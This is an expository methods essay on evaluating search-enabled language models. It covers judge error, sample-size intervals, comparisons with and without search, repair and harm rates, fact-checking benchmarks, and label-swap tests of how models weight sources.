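A judge's errors can make search appear to improve accuracy when it doesn't. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time with or without search, and the judge accepts 95% of right answers. Without search, the judge rejects 85% of wrong answers, so it accepts 63% of all answers. With search, citations may make the wrong answers more convincing. If the judge rejects only 75% of them, it accepts 67% of all answers, and search appears to have added 4 points. Because error rates can vary in this way, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) asks researchers to justify using one set of error rates for several models. The same justification is needed when comparing one model with and without search.

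The human graders should therefore see answers from both conditions, without knowing the judge's verdict or whether the model had search. Links would reveal the condition, so the evaluator may have to remove them. Such checks vary in size and quality. For EvoBrowseComp, two experts labelled 800 answers, and the best of nine candidate judges had a correlation of 0.864 with their labels. That helps in choosing a judge but doesn't give the two error rates needed for the correction. In Kaplan's check, an AI assistant labelled 60 replies and a human labelled only 20 of them, so the check mostly measured agreement between models.

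A judge can be consistent without being correct. When Kaplan's judge graded 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and its inconsistency accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compared three judges on a safety test and found that the choice of judge was the largest source of variance, at 43.8%. These findings are compatible because grading the same reply twice with one judge can't reveal a bias that affects both grades.

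Anand shows that when one judge scores answers against a rubric, adding more questions does not remove its bias toward particular systems. Asking the judge to compare two answers directly nearly eliminated this bias in Anand's data, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The evaluator therefore has to run each comparison in both orders.

### How many questions are enough

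Suppose a model answers 70% of the prompts in a test correctly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval for small tests like many of those described here. For a share *p* of *n* independent questions, the 95% interval is:

*(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96*

| Prompts | Right answers | 95% interval | Width |
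|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 | 52% to 83% | 31 points |
| 500 | 350 | 66% to 74% | 8 points |

With 30 prompts, the result is compatible with a model that is right little more than half the time and with one that is right five times in six. The more familiar normal approximation can be badly misleading with so few prompts. If a model gets all 30 right, the approximation gives an interval of zero width, implying that the model can never fail, while the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%.

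These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but claims in the same answer are not, because one bad page can make several of them wrong. If 30 answers contain ten claims each, and the correlation between claims in the same answer is 0.5, the 300 claims carry as much information as 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55, independent claims. An evaluator who calculates an interval by resampling should therefore draw whole questions, keeping each question's claims and repeat runs together. On one reading test, Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error, the usual measure of sampling uncertainty, three times as large.

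Questions built from the same page or template are related too. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 maths problems. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Resampling whole templates still produced 95% intervals that contained the true score only 85% of the time, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates vary. It is better to use many unrelated sources from the start.

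The evaluator should also state the smallest effect the test could reliably detect. Kaplan defines this as the change a test would detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, which is 2.8 standard errors. Suppose search changes whether the answer is right on 30% of questions, in either direction. If the evaluator asks the same *n* questions with and without search, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.3/*n*). The smallest detectable effect is then about 28 points with 30 questions and 7 points with 500. Halving that effect requires four times as many questions.

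Even these figures account only for the choice of questions. In two applications, Messing found that standard errors were 53% to 70% too small when they ignored other choices, such as the judge and the prompt's wording.

A study that finds no difference should also report a range. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. In this example, if the scores with and without search were identical, that range would extend about 16 points either side of zero with 30 questions and about 4 points with 500.

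## Running the same model with and without search

An evaluator can measure how much search changes a model's answers by asking it the same questions with and without a search tool. But it takes more than these two conditions to determine why search helped or failed to help. A gain may be small because the model could already answer the questions without search, rarely searched, searched badly or didn't use the results.

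### Four conditions

| Condition | What the model gets | What the gap from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | No search tool and no documents | |
| Search available | A search tool, which it may use or not | The total effect of offering search |
| Search required | The same tool, with an obligation to search before answering | The cost of answering without searching |
| Good evidence supplied | A passage containing the answer, placed in the prompt | The cost of failing to find and open the right page |

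Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly without search, 65% when search is available, 70% when search is required and 92% when given good evidence. Offering search adds 25 points. Of the 35 points still missing, the model loses 5 by not searching when it should, 22 by not finding the right evidence, and 8 by failing to use evidence it has. The 8 points are probably an underestimate, because a real search returns the right page among many others. Requiring search can also lower accuracy, if the model was right to trust its memory and the extra searches bring in bad pages. An evaluator can also remove the supporting documents from the search results to see whether an answer depended on them.

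A model that is required to search may still answer without reading any documents. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) tests a rule called READ-GATE, which rejects an agent's final answer if the agent has not yet read a document. The model, retrieval system, judge and reasoning effort stayed the same. On questions the agent had answered without reading when the rule was off, the rule raised accuracy by 14.9 to 19.9 points, depending on the dataset. Across all questions the gain was smaller, at 3.2 to 9.4 points, because the rule changes nothing when the agent has already read something.

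Walters and colleagues gave models 50 outdated claims about sport and either put the relevant page in the prompt or left the model to find it. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of the claims when it had to find the relevant Wikipedia page in a list of search results, and none when the page was in the prompt. It had opened no page in any of the 14 failures. Qwen3 8B improved less when given the page, from 16 errors in 49 answers to 8 in 49.

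Evaluators who supply a page themselves can also change whether it comes before or after the question. In an ordinary search, the question comes first and long pages follow. When Walters and colleagues repeated the full prompt after each page a model opened, the models corrected 41 of 157 failed checks (26.1%), although the pages were the same. Evaluators who supply evidence should therefore put it after the question, as a search would, or test both orders.

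### Holding everything else fixed

Reasoning mode can affect answers as much as search does. Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) found in *COMMUNITYFACT* that turning on reasoning without search raised Grok 4.3's score on a fact-checking test from 53.9 to 71.6 out of 100. For Qwen3-32B, it lowered the score from 65.7 to 61.2. If an evaluator compared Grok answering immediately with Grok reasoning and searching, the difference would reflect both reasoning and search.

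The wording of the prompt can also affect the results. Walters and colleagues found that requiring a fixed answer line, which allowed the model to reply that it could not verify a claim, cut GPT-5.6 Luna's endorsement of false claims by 17.5 points. A search prompt that tells the model to rely on evidence may have a similar effect before the model has found any. The safest approach is to use the same wording in both conditions, including the date and any instruction about guessing, and change only whether the model has the search tool.

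Even successive models from one developer can behave very differently. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. This rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly among those it does not answer correctly. Accuracy rose only modestly, so the main change was in how often the model declined to answer.

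A measured effect of search applies to one combination of model and search tool, because the same model can behave differently with another tool. Luna opened no page in over half of its searches with OpenAI's own tool. That share was only 9.9% when Walters and colleagues gave it a frozen list of ten results and separate tools for searching and opening pages.

### Repairs and harms

Once the conditions match, the evaluator can compare the two answers to each question. Suppose a model answers 200 questions in both conditions:

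| | Right with search | Wrong with search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Wrong closed-book | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 88% with search. The repair rate, the share of wrong closed-book answers that become right with search, is 26/40, or 65%. The harm rate, the share of right closed-book answers that become wrong with search, is 10/160, or 6.25%. Each rate is based on only part of the sample, which makes it less precise. The 95% Wilson intervals run from about 50% to 78% for repairs and from 3% to 11% for harms.

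McNemar's test checks whether the overall gain could be due to chance. It ignores the 164 questions with the same outcome in both conditions, since they give no reason to prefer either. If search made no difference, each of the other 36 would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The test statistic is:

*(26 − 10)² ÷ (26 + 10) = 7.1*

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. By an exact calculation, the probability of getting a split at least this uneven by chance is 1.1%. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 2 to 14 points, so there is good evidence that search helped, but the size of the gain is quite uncertain.

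The same 8-point gain could come from 16 repairs and no harms, or from 36 repairs and 20 harms. In the second case, search would cause the model to get wrong one in eight of the questions it could already answer correctly. A user who mostly asks about things the model knows would do better with the first system, although both have the same average accuracy.

The two rates also allow an evaluator to estimate how search would affect a different set of questions. If *a* is closed-book accuracy, *r* the repair rate and *h* the harm rate, then:

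*change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h*

In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.65 − 0.8 × 0.0625, or 8 points. If the model already knew 95% of the answers and the rates stayed the same, search would lower accuracy by 2.7 points. Search stops helping once the model knows *r* ÷ (*r* + *h*) of the answers, or about 91%. In practice the rates would probably change, because the questions a better-informed model still gets wrong tend to be harder. Even so, a search tool that once helped a model can lower its accuracy as the model learns more, unless the harm rate falls too.

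Some of these changes would happen without search, because models vary from run to run. If a second closed-book run gets 6 of the 160 originally correct answers wrong and 6 of the 40 originally wrong answers right, the apparent harm rate is 3.75% and the apparent repair rate is 15%. McNemar's test allows for such changes because they tend to cancel out, but the harm and repair rates include them. The evaluator should report the rates from a repeated closed-book run beside those from search.

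In a real example from Kale, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 783 questions about facts from before its training cutoff, with and without search, and chose to search on 681 of them. Search corrected 295 (67.4%) of the 438 it had answered wrongly without search. Of the 243 it had answered correctly, it missed 33 (13.6%) with search. Outdated pages are one possible cause. Search was clearly worthwhile on these questions, but the harm rate was more than twice that in the worked example.

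### Two fact-checking tests

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say that it lacked information. The researchers measured performance by macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the six labels. Each label's F1 score combines how often the model was right when it used the label with how often it used the label when it should have. A perfect score is 1.

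They also built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave models the summaries most similar to each claim. The table shows results with six summaries per claim. The table's figures for search are for each model's search-enabled version.

| Model | Neither | Search only | Summaries only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
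| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

With search, the GPT scores were higher by 0.50 and, before rounding, 0.35. But the GPT search models were separate versions released in March 2025, while the ordinary models dated from July and November 2024, so some of the gain may come from other differences between the versions. The search models also linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 44% to 46% of their answers, so they often found a page that stated the expected verdict.

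For Gemini, the researchers could switch search on and off in the same model, which makes a cleaner comparison. Both Gemini models scored lower with search on. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a web address in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, and Flash Thinking in none. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble retrieving useful sources. But an evaluator would need the search log to tell whether a model that cited no links had searched at all.

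The summaries raised macro F1 by 233% on average across the models and settings tested. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is access to the right information, since leading models can reason well enough once they have it. However, every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the six supplied for 98% of claims. A model could therefore score well by finding the matching claim and copying its label. The experiment shows that a database of past fact-checks is useful for claims that someone has already checked, but not that the models could reach the same verdicts from the evidence. Removing the verdicts from the summaries would test that better, although the remaining text might still reveal some of them.

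The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, struggled even to copy a label, scoring 0.38 with six summaries. GPT-4o mini's results also suggest that search can interfere with a model's use of good evidence. Given the same summaries, its search version did worse than the ordinary version, though again the two versions differed in other ways.

Singh and colleagues tested newer models on claims from Community Notes, the feature through which volunteers on the social network X add corrections to misleading posts. They used GPT-5.5 to turn posts and notes from 2025 into 15,992 separate claims in five languages, labelled true or false according to the notes. The test set has 3,578 claims on politics and finance. These are the overall macro F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100:

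| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning, no search | Search | Search plus links from the notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 | 77.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 | 85.8 |

The gain from search depends on the baseline. With search, Grok gained 30 points over its direct answers but 12 over its answers with reasoning. Singh and colleagues set reasoning effort to medium wherever the option applied, which suggests the search runs also used reasoning. If so, 12 points is the fairer estimate of search's effect. Even this comparison is inexact, because the search prompt included an instruction to base verdicts on evidence rather than plausibility.

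GPT-5-nano's low direct score of 38.1 may also be a poor measure of how many of the claims it had information on. A program that labelled every claim true would score 38.6 on this test set, so the model may have given nearly the same verdict to everything.

Links from the notes led to statistically significant gains for GPT-5-nano and Grok. Gemini did slightly worse with them, but the difference was not significant. To see whether the models followed the links, Singh and colleagues measured how far the websites each model cited overlapped with those in the notes. The overlap rose from 0.13 to 0.56 for GPT-5-nano and from 0.62 to 0.94 for Grok, but stayed near zero for Gemini. A link gives a model evidence only if the model opens the page. Grok cited fewer addresses per answer with the links, 13.9 instead of 21.9, so its improvement did not come from citing more pages.

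The links come from the same notes that determined the labels, so models that follow the links have an advantage. The labels are also imperfect. The researchers' own reviewers independently judged 361 of the claims and agreed with 90.3% of the labels. A model that judged every claim as the reviewers did would be marked wrong on almost a tenth of them, so the test cannot reliably rank models that are much better than Grok 4.3.

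### Models that do not search and models that guess

Even when search is available, the system may answer some questions without searching. The Tow Center's researchers gave this explanation for ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture. According to Columbia Journalism Review, AI companies use automated systems to decide which questions need a search, and do not disclose how they work. Perplexity, whose service also denied the capture, told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which can lead it to use less computing power on an answer. An evaluator who asked such a question once with search available and once without could conclude that search made no difference when the system had not searched either time.

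Missed searches can account for a large share of errors. In Kale's test of 288 questions whose answers had changed after training, GPT-5-mini did not search on 36 questions and got all of them wrong, which made up about 40% of its 91 errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 18 of its roughly 97 errors without searching. Both models' other errors came after at least one search, so requiring a search would have helped GPT-5-mini more.

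The evaluator should report the effect on all questions, which measures the value of offering search, and separately the effect on questions where the model searched. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gain was 33 points across all 783 questions and 38 points on the 681 where it searched. On the other 102, it got 81 right without the search tool and about 80 with it, so having the tool available but not using it made almost no difference.

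Comparing searched questions with unsearched ones in a single run would be misleading, because the questions Haiku searched were much harder for it. Its closed-book accuracy was 36% on those questions and 79% on the rest. With search available, it was right on 74% of the questions it searched and 78% of the others, so the lower figure does not show that searching hurts. Similarly, its accuracy of 35% on questions it searched twice does not show that a second search is harmful, because the model probably searched again when the first search had not settled the question.

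Models also differ in how readily they guess when they can't search, which changes how much search seems to help. For example, Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 92% for one OpenAI model and 51% for its successor.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The cautious one declines the other 40, while the guesser answers them all and gets 10 right by luck. With search, both find the answers to 60% of those 40 and decline the rest. Both then score 84, but search appears to add 24 points for the cautious model and only 14 for the guesser. The guesser also has a harm rate of 4/70, because it now declines 4 questions it had guessed correctly. This is an improvement in soundness, although the table counts it as harm. The repair rate is 60% for both models, so it is a better comparison here than the gain in accuracy.

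The evaluator can record whether each answer was right, wrong or declined, to distinguish cases where search replaced "I don't know" with a right answer from cases where it corrected a confident error. Deducting points for wrong answers also separates models that decline when unsure from models that guess. Artificial Analysis does this in its AA-Omniscience test, which doesn't penalize declining, and a score of zero means that the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, so comparisons need the same version of both the test and the model.

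### Failing to find evidence and failing to use it

Questions about news from the past few hours can test a model's search with little help from its memory. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day. The stories came from six regional services in different languages. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% correct, and GPT-4o mini did worst, with 69.0%.

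The researchers also switched search off for the questions from the US and Canada. For five of the chatbots, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Their training data ended at least a year before the events, so they could not have remembered the answers. But they could use background knowledge to rule out unlikely options, and guessing at random among the five options would give 20%.

The loss of 31 to 46 points without search is a minimum estimate of how often search was needed, because it equals the share of answers that search corrected minus the share it made wrong. The multiple-choice format probably reduces the gain from search, because eliminating options helps most when a model has no evidence. In a separate one-day test with search on, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70% when the researchers removed the options.

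Results also varied by language, and all six chatbots did worst in Hindi, with 79.3% correct overall, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other services. Search added as little as 15 points in Hindi, for GPT-5. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and English sources often gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, while English maritime sources said 10% to 12%.

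Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort all 1,497 errors into eight categories by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it had relied on a source about the same topic that gave different details. Together, these failures to find the right evidence made up 71.5% of errors. Failures to use evidence, such as misreading a page or overriding it with prior beliefs, made up about 19%. The remaining 9% were badly formatted answers. In one of these, GPT-5 explained that option D was correct but submitted option A.

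Finding evidence and using it are harder to separate than these figures suggest. All three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, and choosing among sources is part of using evidence. One question asked for the budget per episode of the Canadian television series *Heated Rivalry*. The BBC gave it as less than C$5 million, or US$3.6 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found two sources with the Canadian figure, but it confused the currencies and answered C$3.6 million because another source gave "about $3.6 million", which it treated as more specific.

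Some answers counted as errors may also have been better supported than the BBC's. Asked for the average audience of *Dawson's Creek*, Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from figures for each season and answered five million. The expected answer was six million because the BBC article said "about six million". A question based on one article tests whether a model finds that article's version of a fact, which is not always the best-supported one.

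The most direct way to separate the two kinds of failure is to repeat each missed question with the right article in the prompt. If the model then answers correctly, it had failed to find the evidence or to pick it out from other pages. If it still answers wrongly, either it failed to use the evidence or the expected answer is faulty.

Kale tried something similar, though without guaranteeing that the evidence was right. A program sent each of the 288 questions to Google and took the top two results. The model summarised their titles and snippets and answered from the summary, with its own search tool switched off. Accuracy rose from 71.4% to 90.9% for GPT-5 and from 66.2% to 88.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which removed about two-thirds of each model's errors. This suggests that these models were better at using evidence than at finding it. But Kale had chosen questions that an ordinary search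 can answer in its first one or two results, and the program changed the search engine, the query and the decision to search at once. To learn which change helped, an evaluator would have to test them one at a time.

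## Testing how a model weights its sources

When two pages disagree, the publishers' names may affect a model's answer as much as the content does. An evaluator can measure this effect with a counterfactual test, which changes only one feature of the evidence, such as the publisher's name, and checks whether the answer changes. The test measures the model's source preference, which is its tendency to side with one kind of source whether or not that kind is more reliable. To find out whether the model weights sources soundly, the evaluator also has to compare this preference with how often each source is right.

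### The label-swap test

The test has five steps:

1. Write two equally plausible statements that conflict on one detail, such as two tables that give different headquarters for the same invented company.
2. Show the model both statements without naming a source, and record the probability it gives to answer A.
3. Add a source to each statement, for example a government agency to A and a social media user to B, and record the probability again.
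4. Swap the sources, so that the agency now backs B.
5. Repeat every step with the statements in the opposite order, and average the results over many pairs.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, define the source preference as:

*SP = P(A with labels) − P(A without labels)*

If the model gives A a probability of 0.52 without labels and 0.71 when the agency backs it, SP is 0.19, or 19 percentage points in the agency's favour. Subtracting the first figure removes any preference for A unrelated to the sources. Schuster and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the models. If a provider does not release these probabilities, the evaluator can ask the question many times and use the share of runs in which the model chooses A.

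Some models respond strongly to the order of reports in the prompt. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) found in *What Counts as Evidence?* that changing where reports appeared moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points on average.

Schuster and colleagues reverse the order but compare with the unlabelled answer instead of swapping the labels. Swapping the labels as well helps when the model already strongly prefers one answer. If it gives A a probability of 0.95 without labels, an agency's support can add at most 5 points, however much the model favours agencies, but moving the agency to B could subtract many more. In the example above, suppose the probability of A falls to 0.35 after the swap. The agency's label then shifts the probability by 19 points in one arrangement and 17 in the other, an average of 18. Some studies instead report the full difference between the two labelled results, here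 36 points, so their figures are about twice as high as SP.

Earlier research varied the text of the pages instead of the source. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, paired contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web passages arguing for yes or no. They showed a model one passage from each side, in both orders, and counted how often its answer agreed with each passage. Adding scientific references to a passage or making its tone more objective either made no difference or made it less convincing. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question made the passage substantially more convincing, although the line contained no evidence. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now very old. The models also saw no web addresses or publication dates, so the experiment did not test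 how they treated different publishers.

### Preferences among invented sources

Schuster and colleagues invented both the facts and the sources, so that a model could not draw on what it had learned about a particular newspaper. They created 7,440 conflicting pairs by changing one detail at a time about 373 fictional people, organisations, products and other entities. The sources were government agencies, newspapers, people with common American names, and social media users with handles such as @GrantedMortal7505. They tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. All are well behind the leading models of December 2026.

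Every model favoured a statement with a source over one marked as having none. When both statements had sources, the overall ranking put government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government and newspapers over both individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects.

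The ranking does not show that some preferences are much stronger than others. Gemma 3 4B favoured a government agency over no source by 29.6 points, but over a social media user by only 3.4 points.

Forcing the models to choose between two answers might have created preferences that would disappear if they could decline, so Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered". Eleven models still produced the same ranking. Most gave the new option less than half the probability, although nothing in the tables themselves could settle the question. For Qwen2.5 32B, adding sources lowered the probability of declining from 59.4% to 45.8%, which is reasonable if one source deserves more trust than the other.

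### When a weak source repeats itself

Schuster and colleagues next tested three arrangements in which one government agency disagreed with social media users. The last column shows how far each arrangement moved the models' answers, on average, compared with when each side supplied one table.

| Arrangement | What supports the social media answer | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, two tables | The same table twice, each under a different user's name | 33.9 points |
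| Two users, one table | The table once, under both names | 6.2 points |
| One user, two tables | The same table twice, under one name | 30.0 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media answer in the first and third arrangements but kept the government's answer in the second. They were responding mainly to repeated text, since a second copy from the same user, which adds no evidence, moved them about five times as far as the extra name did.

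Reprinted agency reports can create the same conditions in an ordinary search. Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking.

The researchers then trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with a repeated table as it had given without one. The training used newspapers and individuals as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users. When an agency's claim conflicted with a statement without a source, the training and a prompt about credibility together cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency.

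This fix teaches the model to keep its earlier preferences, whether or not they were justified. It also brought the first two arrangements in the table closer together, so the trained model may give too little weight to a second user who actually checked the fact. A test of such a fix should include independent confirmation as well as copies.

Zhang and colleagues separated repetition from independent evidence more fully, using scenarios that specified where each report came from. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report moved the choice by 2.0 points, and having a second speaker pass on the same report moved it by 5.7. When the second speaker instead had a separate observation, the choice moved by a further 58.7 points. This is close to what a sound reasoner would do. The older models in Schuster and colleagues' test behaved very differently, but the prompts also differed, so the models alone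 may not explain the gap. Copied web pages are often not labelled as copies, so a model that discounts labelled copies may still count unlabelled ones.

### Stated and actual preferences

Asking a model which sources it trusts is quicker than testing its choices, but the answers don't always match those choices. Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, then compared the answers with the models' choices between conflicting tables. They tested 13 models on 15 contrasts between sources, for a total of 195 cases. In 139, the model's stated preference pointed in the same direction as the one shown in its choices and was significantly stronger. In 38, about one in five, it pointed in the opposite direction. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favored younger people over older ones when the tables conflicted, but rated older people as more credible when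 asked.

The models also agreed with each other more in their stated preferences (0.77, where 1 means identical rankings) than in their actual ones (0.59). An evaluator who relied on direct questions would therefore have overestimated how alike the models were.

Other experiments found similar gaps between how models rate sources and how they use them. Wan and colleagues saw little relation between how convincing a model rated a passage and how often it followed that passage. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found that GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher follower counts when choosing between stories. Researchers can use direct questions to decide which contrasts to test, but they need to observe the model's choices to learn how it uses sources.

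### Familiar brands

Khan and colleagues tested 12 mostly small models using the names of sources the models were likely to know, including newspapers, scientific journals and online shops. They showed a model two versions of the same news story, attached a different outlet to each and asked which had higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences and largely agreed on how to rank the outlets. These preferences were not necessarily a mistake, because the stories had the same content and the outlet's name was the only remaining evidence about standards.

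Some preferences also changed sensibly with the subject. When choosing papers for a seminar, models picked the one labelled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the topic was health, but only 19% of the time if it was computer vision. An overall ranking of journals would not have shown this difference, so an evaluator should test each source on the subjects it covers.

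Other preferences were harder to justify. Models sometimes treated a source differently depending on whether they were given its age in years or its founding date, although both gave the same information. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when the source was identified by name but only 53% when it was identified by its X handle, @apfactcheck, so a test that used only the handle would have missed most of the preference.

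Khan and colleagues also used real news from a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning reports of the same event. For each of 3,855 events, a model had to choose one of three articles. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Most of the larger models favoured articles labelled with the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets, even when the text came from a right-leaning one. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce this preference and sometimes strengthened it.

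A text's stated source can also affect how a model judges it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models assess 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models agreed closely when no author was given, but much less when the researchers attributed the statements to another model or to a person of a particular nationality.

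### Preferences in live search

In ordinary searches, a model may choose one source more often because that source has better items. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, therefore compared items that met the same requirements. They gave 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or academic papers to 12 agents, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each agent wrote its own queries, received up to ten results from the live web and selected those worth showing the user.

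Song and colleagues had another model judge which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing where the result came from. They then paired results from different sites that met the same requirements. They also rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position. From these comparisons, they estimated how much more or less often an agent selected a site's results than an average site's.

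All 12 agents favoured some sites and avoided others in every domain. They all favoured Walmart, for instance, but only two favoured Target, another general retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

The researchers next compared items of unequal quality, where the better item met every requirement the worse one did, plus one more. The agents chose the worse item in a median of 68% of comparisons when it came from a favoured site and the better one came from an avoided site. The figure was 2% when the sites were swapped, and 19% when neither site was favoured or avoided. So the agents could usually recognise the better item, but the site's name often outweighed the difference in quality.

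Song and colleagues calculated the 68% figure only from comparisons in which the agent chose exactly one of the two items. Agents could select several results, so the figure is not the share of searches that gave users a worse item. The agents saw only titles, snippets and web addresses and could not open pages. "Worse" means that the title and snippet showed the item meeting one requirement fewer than the other item, though the full page might have shown that it met the missing requirement.

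Song and colleagues also ran a label-swap test on the real search results to isolate the effect of a site's name. They removed site names from the text and showed each item once with a favoured site's address and once with an avoided one's, in both orders. When choosing between two products, GPT-5.6 Luna selected the item with the favoured address 63.5% of the time and the other 36.5%, a difference of 27 points. For Llama 4 Maverick, the difference was 64.7 points. Effects were usually smaller for accommodation and academic papers. For accommodation, the effect was not statistically significant for three agents. The difference was less than 5 points for Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.1 8B, and 13.3 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash, based on only 15 pairs of items.

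### From preference to sound weighting

A preference for certain sources can be useful, because a source's name may be informative. Among the 20 sites that appeared most often for each agent, those whose items met more requirements on average tended to get higher preference scores, with correlations of 0.78 for products, 0.60 for accommodation and 0.68 for papers.

Song and colleagues showed how training could produce such a preference. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, each labeled with one of two invented shop names. After training in which one shop had the better product in 80% of the pairs, the models chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time when both products met the same requirements. They chose the two shops' products about equally often when each shop had had the better product in half of the training pairs.

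A shop's record can reasonably be used to break a tie or fill in a missing detail, but it matters less once the detail is known. In one test, Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both products. This reduced how often Tulu 3 8B chose the favoured shop by 28.3 percentage points, from 87.6%. The reduction for Qwen3.5-27B was only 2.8 points, from 96.4%, so the missing price explained little of that model's preference.

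An evaluator needs each source's track record to judge whether the model's preference for one source is the right size. In the label-swap example, the agency's support raised the probability of A from 0.52 to 0.71, which multiplied the odds of A by about 2.3. If the agency's record justified a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 and the social media user's a ratio of 2 to 1, the odds should have risen tenfold, to a probability of about 0.92. The model would have favoured the right source but given its record too little weight. If the two sources were equally reliable, the 19-point shift would have been unjustified.

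Tests therefore have to vary reliability independently of fame. In most of the experiments above, a government agency or well-known brand was also the source a reader would expect to be more accurate, so the results cannot show whether the model responded to accuracy or fame. Counting how many reputable sites a model cites has the same weakness.

To separate the effect of a source's fame from that of its track record, an evaluator can invent a famous source and an obscure one and show the model how often each has been right. The famous source has the better record in half the trials, and the obscure one does in the other half. A sound model should change its answer when the records are swapped. Fame should make little difference once the model knows the records.

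Zhang and colleagues ran the part of this test that concerns records. Two sources disagreed, and 7 of one source's 8 earlier reports had proved correct, compared with 4 of the other's 8. The researchers then exchanged the two records and kept everything else the same. In a separate request, they asked which source had the better record. These are the results for six of the 13 models, on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

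| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of exchanging the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

Almost all of these models could identify which source had done better, but some barely used that information. When there are two possible answers and nothing else separates them, the better source is right with a probability of about 7/8, so the best choice changes whenever the records do. The ideal result is therefore 100 points, which GPT-6 Sol achieved.

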